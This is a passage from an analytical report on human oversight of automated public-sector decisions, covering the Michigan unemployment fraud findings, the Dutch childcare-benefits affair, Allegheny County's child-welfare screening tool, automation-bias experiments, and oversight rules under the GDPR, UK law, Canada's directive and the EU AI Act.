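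During that time appeals piled up, with more than 26,000 waiting by April 2015. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), which covers an investigation by the state's Auditor General, reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 8% would be too low an estimate for the findings that were not appealed. Even so, it was a very clear warning that the agency could have seen in its own results each month. Claimants had appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from these years, so the judges could do little about the great majority.

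US Congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to re-examine the other cases. The state began with those the computer had decided alone. It did not commit to reviewing all the cases in which staff had taken part until January 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Staff involvement had made those cases seem less urgent, which delayed the correction for thousands of people. The state also reassigned the head of the agency that month (Associated Press, 2017).

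Lawmakers responded with *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016), which aimed to bar the agency from imposing sanctions over a discrepancy found by a computer unless a person had examined evidence that the violation was intentional. This requires more than an official's presence, because following the old logic trees would not produce such evidence.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation for other harm took much longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their right to due process. That autumn the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced. Bridge Michigan reports that the settlement covers about 3,200 people and quotes their lawyer as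 saying that each would recover more than 100% of their losses.

That leaves out most of the people affected, whom the agency had at first estimated at more than 40,000. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge praised the result for the people the lawyers could represent under the Supreme Court's limits. That court had earlier ruled that one of the three original plaintiffs sued too late because he had not filed within six months of losing his property. This deadline was hard to meet for people who did not know why their tax refund had disappeared. The separate federal lawsuit also failed against the agency's supervisors. The appeals court decided that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

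A later dispute suggests that the agency still did not always wait for an appeal before collecting. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for people whom the agency had ordered to repay benefits before it decided, among other things, whether their appeals were on time. These claims date from the pandemic, years after the agency had turned off automatic fraud findings. A judge approved the settlement in May 2025, according to LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025), and the agency could then resume collecting overpayments.

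### The Dutch risk model

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. Parents receive it in advance, and the authority works out the final amount after the year ends. During the 2010s it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded sums that many could never repay. Much of the harm came from decisions other than the use of an algorithm, though people often describe the case as an algorithm scandal.

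The authority introduced a risk classification model in 2013. It was AI in the narrow sense because it learned from past applications. Officials reviewed the new applications with the highest scores and decided what to do next, so the model was formally decision support.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which many foreign nationals have, so the tax authority did not need to know who was Dutch to assess risk. The tax authority had stopped using nationality in the model in 2018. In 2021 the regulator fined it €2.75 million for using nationality in the model and for two related uses of nationality data.

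Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* says that the reviewing official received a file with a high risk score but no information about why the model had scored it so highly. She could not tell whether the cause was an unusual number of childcare hours or the applicant's passport, so she could not discount a reason she would have thought improper. She also had no particular point to check. Giving a reviewer a suspicion without the grounds for it seems worse than giving her both or neither, and DWP's blinding at least lets its staff start without a suspicion.

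### Group suspicion and all-or-nothing recovery

People also chose targets without the model. A special team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and the authority then stopped the benefits of their clients as a group. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had used one of these agencies. The authority had stopped their payments in 2014 without first establishing that each family had done something wrong, and then left many of them waiting far too long for answers to their objections. In 2019 a government advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner described the authority's attitude as institutional bias. Officials had assumed that the parents were guilty and read their paperwork accordingly.

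The way the authority recovered money turned a small fault into a ruinous debt. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose that childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent could document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. If the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the proven costs, she would have had to repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed €10,000.

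The model influenced who had to face this rule, but the rule did not depend on the model. A parent whom an official had picked at random would have owed the same amount, and a model with no nationality data would still have sent people into the same process. For someone selected because of her nationality, the discrimination and the harsh recovery were separate wrongs that made each other worse.

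Officials and ministers long maintained that the law required full recovery. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed with them for years, so parents who appealed usually lost. In October 2019, although the statute had not changed, the court changed its interpretation and held that the authority could consider the circumstances and recover a proportionate amount.

The authority made matters worse by labelling some parents' debts as the result of intent or gross negligence. Those parents could not get the usual instalment plan based on what they could afford. As in Michigan, officials often applied the label without good evidence of what the person had intended.

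### How the Dutch affair came to light

Parents and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, challenged the group stops from 2014. In 2017 the authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The Ombudsman's report came out the same year. The government acknowledged serious wrongdoing only in 2019, after persistent questions from two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. Detection therefore took about five years from the 2014 stops, and for at least two of those years the authority had warnings from its own lawyer and the Ombudsman.

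In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

Redress has been slow and expensive. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, because working out individual losses would take years. It also cancelled many debts. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, but were still assessing claims for losses above the standard sum. Such losses are hard to establish for someone who lost a home or a job about ten years earlier. The total number of victims is also weak evidence about the model, since it includes people whom the authority selected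 in other ways.

### What made review ineffective

Rules that left no discretion did the most damage in both countries, because reviewers can correct only what they have the authority to treat as an error. A well-informed examiner in Michigan with an afternoon for each file would still have had to record fraud when a questionnaire was not returned. Before October 2019, a Dutch official who knew why the model had flagged a parent would still have demanded repayment of the full year's benefit if a receipt was missing.

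Both agencies assumed guilt when information was missing. Michigan inferred intent from an unanswered form, and the Dutch authority inferred fraud from a gap in the paperwork. Missing information is very common among people who have moved house or lost a job. Reviewers who had to find evidence of intent before confirming an accusation would have stopped many of these cases, even with the same flags and software.

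Hiding the reasons for a flag mattered most in the Dutch case, where reviewers could not have recognised the model's discrimination from single files. In Michigan, the reason was often simple enough that staff could have seen it, but they lacked the claimant's account, which the agency had either lost or never obtained.

The evidence on workload is weaker, because there is no comparison between busy and less busy reviewers in either place. Michigan did have backlogs, and experiments on automation bias suggest that tired staff may well have accepted findings they should have questioned. But hiring more examiners to apply the same logic trees would have produced the same findings, with an employee's name recorded beside them in the log.

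## Do reviewers catch wrong outputs? Allegheny County and the experiments

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better placed to catch errors than the examiners in Michigan, who had to apply the same rules as the software, or the Dutch officials, who did not know why the model had chosen a file. When Allegheny staff decided which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, they knew what the caller had said, could look up the family's records and were free to disagree with the software. A technical fault gave some of them wrong scores, so researchers could later check whether staff had followed those scores.

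### The screening tool and its fault

When someone reports a concern about a child to the county's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. A needless investigation can frighten the family, and failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It was AI in the narrow sense, because its developers had trained two statistical models on referrals from 2010 to 2014, and it was decision support, because the screener still made the decision. One model estimated how likely the authorities were to place the child outside the home, and the other how likely someone was to report the child again. The tool turned these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the referral. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also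 displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label. Even then, the screener could decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the models with data. Some returned zero when the true value was higher, so a parent with several earlier referrals might be counted as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county later corrected the queries and was open about what had happened. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

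The researchers' data run from January 2015 to December 2017, so they could also compare decisions before and after the launch. They excluded families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse. That left 27,575 records of children in 11,802 referrals.

### What screeners did with the wrong scores

The tool influenced the screeners' decisions, but they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, probably because the county lacked the staff to investigate more, but they chose different ones. Of the referrals that would have been labelled mandatory with correct inputs, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% afterwards.

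| What the screener saw | What correct inputs would have given | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | a higher score | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | the same or a lower score | around 30% |
| Mandatory label | all cases with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | no such label | 57% |

When a family's mid-range score was too low, screeners sent an investigator about twice as often as they did for other families with scores in that range. For referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, they sent investigators in about the same share of cases whatever score appeared, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

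The investigators' later decisions support these choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the referrals mistakenly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all referrals with the label and 45% of referrals overall. Some of these families would have had fairly high scores anyway, but the wrong label probably led to investigations that others would have avoided. Below the highest scores, screeners showed no clear sign of discounting inflated ones. Perhaps they found it safer to investigate needlessly than to risk blame for leaving a child at home. An earlier study of Maryland courts, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found the opposite pattern. When human errors distorted the recommended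 sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but follow ones that were too low for violent crimes.

A screener could make these corrections without realising that a score was wrong. If a caller describes a toddler left alone overnight, she will send an investigator whatever the score. The screeners corrected many individual decisions, but there is no sign that they found the fault in the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found it if the screen had displayed the values behind each score. A screener who had just read about six earlier referrals would have had reason to question a zero on the screen. But with the values displayed, she might also have decided that she no longer needed to open the records.

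In this study, a "correct" score is the one the model would have produced from the right data. That score could still be a poor guide to whether the child was in danger, so the results show how screeners handled a data fault but are weaker evidence of how they handled the model's ordinary mistakes.

### Racial disparities and the limits of the accuracy figures

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked in 2022 whether screeners made the tool's decisions fairer between Black and white children. Shortly before they were to present their paper, the county told them that their data contained errors, including a variable that did not identify individual children reliably. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with new data from the county. The table gives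 the corrected figures for referrals in which the screener had a choice.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The county never let the tool decide alone. The calculation assumes the county would have investigated every child the tool rated as high risk, or 58% of all children, which is a larger share than its staff were investigating. A stricter threshold would have narrowed the gap but probably not closed it, because the mandatory label covered only 26% of children and still had a gap of almost 12 points.

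Screeners therefore prevented much of the disparity that the software would have introduced. But they did not make screening noticeably more equal than it was before the county bought any software. The gap was 7.8 points then and 7.1 with the tool.

The comparison of accuracy reversed with the new data. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners using it were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure also has a problem, because the screener's decision affects the outcome that the tool predicts. If she decides against an investigation, the authorities are less likely to remove the child, and a high score may then count as wrong even though the child was in danger.

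Screeners were also judging something different from what the model predicted. The model predicted events that might be many months away, such as a placement, while a screener has to consider whether the child is safe now. Stapleton and colleagues compare marking a screener against the model's target to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing". In another 2022 paper, *Improving Human–AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed workers at the agency. They found that how much workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family beyond the data, what they believed about the tool's limits and how much pressure they felt from the organisation to use it.

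The figures on wrong scores and racial gaps come from the tool's first two years. The county has since fixed the faulty queries, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate the tool is today. But interest in similar software is widespread. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare.

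### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny's records cannot show whether giving screeners a score made children better off. That requires a comparison with similar families whom staff assess without a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that made this comparison in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

The Colorado tool was also AI in the narrow sense, used for decision support. Its model was trained on about 500,000 child referrals to predict whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14% probability of placement, and a score of 20 to 48%.

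Each weekday, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest referrals. They first read the allegation aloud. One of them, usually the supervisor, then looked up the score, and the team talked until it reached a unanimous decision. The software showed no score for about half of the households, chosen at random, and the team decided those cases as it had before. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the trial compared families with and without the tool over its whole length.

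Staff did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Before the trial, they had trained with examples of when to disagree with it. In one, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, though state law required an investigation. In another, a child might have a long history and a high score, but the new report might not describe abuse or neglect.

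The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a small improvement relative to the ordinary variation between children. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to about twice that size. The researchers had named the six measures in advance, but not the index that combined them.

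The largest effect was among the children with the most worrying records. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower in the group with scores. But 1% of the 4,681 children is only about 47, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

Teams with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable rise in harm. Only about 170 children in the trial (3.6%) were Black, so Grimon and Mills advise caution about that result.

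The researchers compared notes of the teams' discussions and found that staff with a score paid more attention to changes in the family's circumstances and to the new allegation in light of the family's history. The score summarised that history, so teams may have spent less effort searching for it and more on deciding what the new report meant. Teams did not investigate more high-scoring children overall, so the improvement did not come from obeying the score.

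The trial supports giving experienced staff a score, but it did not test whether they would catch a faulty one. The claim that staff with the tool do better than the tool alone is less secure than the hospital results. It rests on simulation, because the law did not allow the county to let software choose which families to investigate. The findings also call for some caution because Rhema Vaithianathan, who had developed the tool with colleagues, helped lead the research programme that included the trial. However, the hospital records came from outside the agency, and the researchers had registered the trial publicly.

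### Experiments on automation bias

In experiments, researchers can choose when to give participants wrong advice, which they could not ethically do with real reports of child abuse. But participants' mistakes harm no one, so experiments lack the stakes of real cases.

In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' employment. Some received a prediction about the teachers from an algorithm and others received it from a human expert, and all of them also received information that contradicted the prediction. The researchers ran the experiment three times, first with 605 members of the public, then with 904, and finally with 1,345 civil servants. None of the three groups followed the algorithm significantly more than the expert.

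That result doesn't show that officials catch bad advice, because there would also be no difference if participants gave in to the algorithm and the expert equally often. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made them more alert to discrimination.

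An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre was less encouraging. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Professional experience may help little here because, as with the Dutch risk model, the discrimination cannot be seen in single cases.

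Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried showing people the suspected bias directly. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or refuse parole in profiles adapted from real US court data. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. Participants' decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity with the chart than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without a chart was marginal. The recommendations were balanced between the groups, and the charts showed randomly generated bias values. The experiment therefore shows that a warning about bias can affect people's decisions, but gives little evidence that they can use such a chart to identify wrong recommendations.

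Training is another possible remedy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify military targets. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their military and AI training may partly explain this, but the academy also selects its students, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was the cause.

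Results like these look less contradictory given who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Of the nine, five recruited online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them a task unlike their normal work. When experts did their usual kind of task, three studies found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none.

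The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the exact counts are unreliable. It also covers fields such as medicine more than benefits administration. But the pattern fits Allegheny, where experienced screeners were making decisions they knew well and had reason to care about. The same pattern would be a concern for an authority that uses temporary staff with daily targets as reviewers, because their working conditions would be closer to those of the online workers.

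### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world on human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and 14 emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, usually without defining it. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement of a single output when it appears, which is narrower than oversight of a whole system.

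His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. In the studies he reviews, people follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones. In London, police officers testing live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations often fail to help, and several experiments found that they made people trust wrong recommendations more. The task itself is also difficult, because an authority usually buys software expecting it to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to recognise when the prediction is wrong.

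Green's second objection is that the requirement makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts blame to the least powerful people involved. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have done better, but the chief had decided to use the system. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it may not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it.

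Allegheny is an exception to the first objection, as Green acknowledges. He also reports other research in which experts' judgements got worse when the algorithm was wrong, and he is right that one county cannot settle the matter. But much of the evidence for his view comes from experiments with members of the public, the kind of study in which Ziadeh and Knoche find automation bias most often. The evidence does not justify presuming that skilled officials will miss wrong outputs, but an authority cannot assume they will catch them merely because they are allowed to disagree.

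The second objection is stronger in Allegheny. The county argued that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. The screeners did use it well, but they were compensating for a fault that the county should have found and fixed, and children should not have had to depend on their doing so. Even perfect reviewers would not settle whether a county should score families by their past contact with the state in the first place.

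Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before an agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open and rigorous tests. People should normally make decisions that need a lot of discretion alone, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. If the agency relies on reviewers, it would also need evidence that they can oversee this particular algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

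The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, and it asks for evidence that an agency could collect. Laws that require capable reviewers would be stronger if agencies had to produce this evidence. A weak point is Green's suggestion that developers start with laboratory experiments on members of the public because these are quick and cheap. People with no experience of the job may miss errors that officials would catch, or question an algorithm that busy officials would follow blindly. Green also wants experiments with practitioners and continued monitoring afterwards, and those deserve most of the money.

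Approval also needs to cover the working system, not just the design. A county council that read an excellent report on Allegheny's two models in 2016 would have learned nothing from it about database queries that returned zeros.

### What reviewers need in order to succeed

Earlier research on automation bias concentrated on the limits of the human mind. *How context matters* (2025), a study of frontline welfare staff who oversee automated systems, focuses on their work setting. This seems the right emphasis, because the same person can be a good reviewer in one office and a useless one in another.

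Independent information probably matters most. Screeners in Allegheny could hear about the child from other people as well as from the computer, and the correct records were still in the county's database when the model received zeros. A reviewer who has only a summary from the same faulty query will see a file that agrees with the score. The order of the information matters too. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. The teams in Colorado read the allegation before they saw the score.

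Allegheny's screeners had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. An authority that introduces a tool has a few years at most before this becomes a practical problem. It could ask new staff to decide some cases without the score, so that they learn what the score leaves out.

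Reviewers need time to use their experience. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry or the task is complex. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each referral, but five people shared the work of finding and discussing the records. An official working alone with the same number of files would be much less likely to notice a discrepancy.

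Staff also need to be able to disagree easily. In Allegheny, as in the plan consultants proposed for Michigan, staff needed a supervisor's approval only to go against the software's strongest recommendation. That arrangement favours agreement, yet screeners declined to investigate a third of the referrals labelled mandatory. They had evidence to show their supervisors, who must often have accepted it, whereas Michigan's examiners had no such opportunity.

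More accurate software can make the reviewer's task harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An official who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. A reviewer who did well when the software was mediocre may therefore do worse after an upgrade, though she will have fewer errors to catch.

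Letting people override recommendations can also do harm. Green describes evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so kept more people in jail. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. This difference partly explains why introducing scores widened the racial gap there.

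A high rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. European and British guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. That is a sensible test for rubber-stamping, but the judges in Kentucky would have passed it. To know whether overrides help, an authority has to find out what happened to people afterwards, as researchers did in Allegheny by checking which families went on to receive services. This is much harder for bail, because a judge who jails a defendant with a low score never learns whether he would have returned for trial.

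## What reasonable human oversight requires

Allegheny's screeners had the experience and the authority to correct wrong scores. Many governments now require human oversight, but their rules differ on which decisions need it. Most of these rules are also clearer about the overseer's authority than about the time she needs to exercise it.

### Which decisions need a person

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to systems that follow fixed rules as well as to AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits authority would normally need such a law.

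The word "solely" leaves a way round the rule, in which one organisation calculates a score and a person at another signs the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to someone known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The lender could not explain the score, and without this ruling SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so under these rules.

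The same reasoning should apply to a ministry that relies on a score from a supplier or another agency. Much depends on the word "strongly", which the Court did not quantify. A score that only selects files for checking, as in the Dutch childcare affair, is harder to bring under the ruling, because an official still has to decide on the benefit. If payment stopped as soon as the software flagged a file, the flag itself would have a significant effect. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

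Britain had the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, but ministers can decide by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of decision.

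The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations may let software make most decisions that significantly affect a person if they inform her and let her respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. For many other decisions, the law now allows human involvement to come only after the decision and only if the person asks for it.

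Canada's federal government bases the level of human oversight it requires on the harm a decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers technology that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, including software that applies fixed rules. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, where effects are at most moderate and probably reversible. A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where effects are serious and difficult or impossible to reverse.

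This puts people where they can prevent the most harm, but it is hard to judge in advance which decisions are reversible. The state can repay a benefit it stopped by mistake, but repayment would not have undone the harm to the woman in the *Goldberg* lawsuit who lost her home before her hearing.

The main US rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and training and, where practicable, a fail-safe of their choice that limits the risk of significant harm.

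Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in size and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, and people know about the AI and can choose whether to take part where that is practicable. The exemption makes small trials easier to start, but it applies when staff know least about how the system fails. The choice to opt out also protects few people if claimants think declining will delay their money.

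The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use. AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them, is generally high-risk and needs human oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system does not stop being high-risk just because a human is involved. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026. AI that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people.

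The AI Act and the US memorandum cover only AI. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software followed fixed rules, so neither would clearly fall under them. The GDPR, the British Act and Canada's directive apply to automated decisions whatever the type of software. That seems the better approach, given the harm that Robodebt and the Michigan software did.

### What the overseer must be able to do

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) identifies four conditions for effective oversight: power to intervene, access to relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS built on this work in its 2025 analysis, then turned its own advice into practical measures in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. It is meant for EU institutions,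 but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to other organisations too.

Under *Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission), the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A factory machine is usually safe once it stops, but halting a benefit system also stops payments, so the authority has to decide in advance which payments will continue and how staff will make them.

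The EDPS checklist would also give reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them pause the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. This goes further than the power to override individual outputs. Allegheny's screeners overrode many scores, but the faulty database queries kept running.

Some overseers have no power. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used a statistical formula, which was not AI in the narrow sense, to adjust teachers' predicted grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the formula.

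Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do and interpret its output correctly. The EDPS checklist adds a plain-language summary of the reasons for each decision, a record of the grounds behind it and a confidence score. The Dutch officials had a risk score but no reasons. Showing reviewers more information can also mislead them, which is why DWP hides its score from them. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation. For work that is not urgent, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's.

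Self-control means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it out, which is difficult when she is exhausted or afraid. Article 14 does little to address this beyond requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and awareness does not help much if she has 150 files to finish by five o'clock. The EDPS checklist is more practical. It recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, rotation between tasks, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions.

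A reviewer with fitting intentions tries to prevent harm to the people affected, and her employer has a large influence on whether she has those intentions. The EDPS reports that in the European Commission's study of hiring and lending, staff tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. A benefits office that rewards reviewers for saving money should expect similar behaviour. Although no law can make an official care about claimants, an agency can stop setting targets for confirmed fraud.

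The EDPS warns that even good reviewers are no substitute for sound software. Under its checklist, a frequent need for human intervention is a sign that a system is not ready for use. By that standard, the system in the earlier example would be unfit if its flags stopped payment. If the flags only placed files in a queue, a reviewer who cleared most of them would be using the system as intended.

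### Who must provide these conditions, and by when

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, often the company that developed the system, and the deployer, here the public authority. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system may endanger people's safety or rights, and tell people when it uses AI in decisions about them.

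This division is sensible because a supplier can build an override button but cannot give reviewers the time to decide whether to use it. The Act also sets no minimum time per case. Authorities might read the duty of "support" as including enough staff, but they could also read it as requiring only a help desk.

Authorities must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Past failures have lasted much longer than that. Michigan took 22 months to switch off automatic fraud findings, and Robodebt ran for more than four years. In such cases, an authority that kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost most of the evidence by the time it started investigating, unless another law required it to keep records for longer.

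These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. They will apply to AI in benefits administration from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the duty to ensure overseers' competence remains in place.

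The Act applies to systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that introduced a benefits model in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years without meeting Article 14, although the GDPR would still apply. It would also have a reason to delay a major redesign, since that would bring the deadline forward.

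| Rule | Who must ensure oversight | What happens if it is missing |
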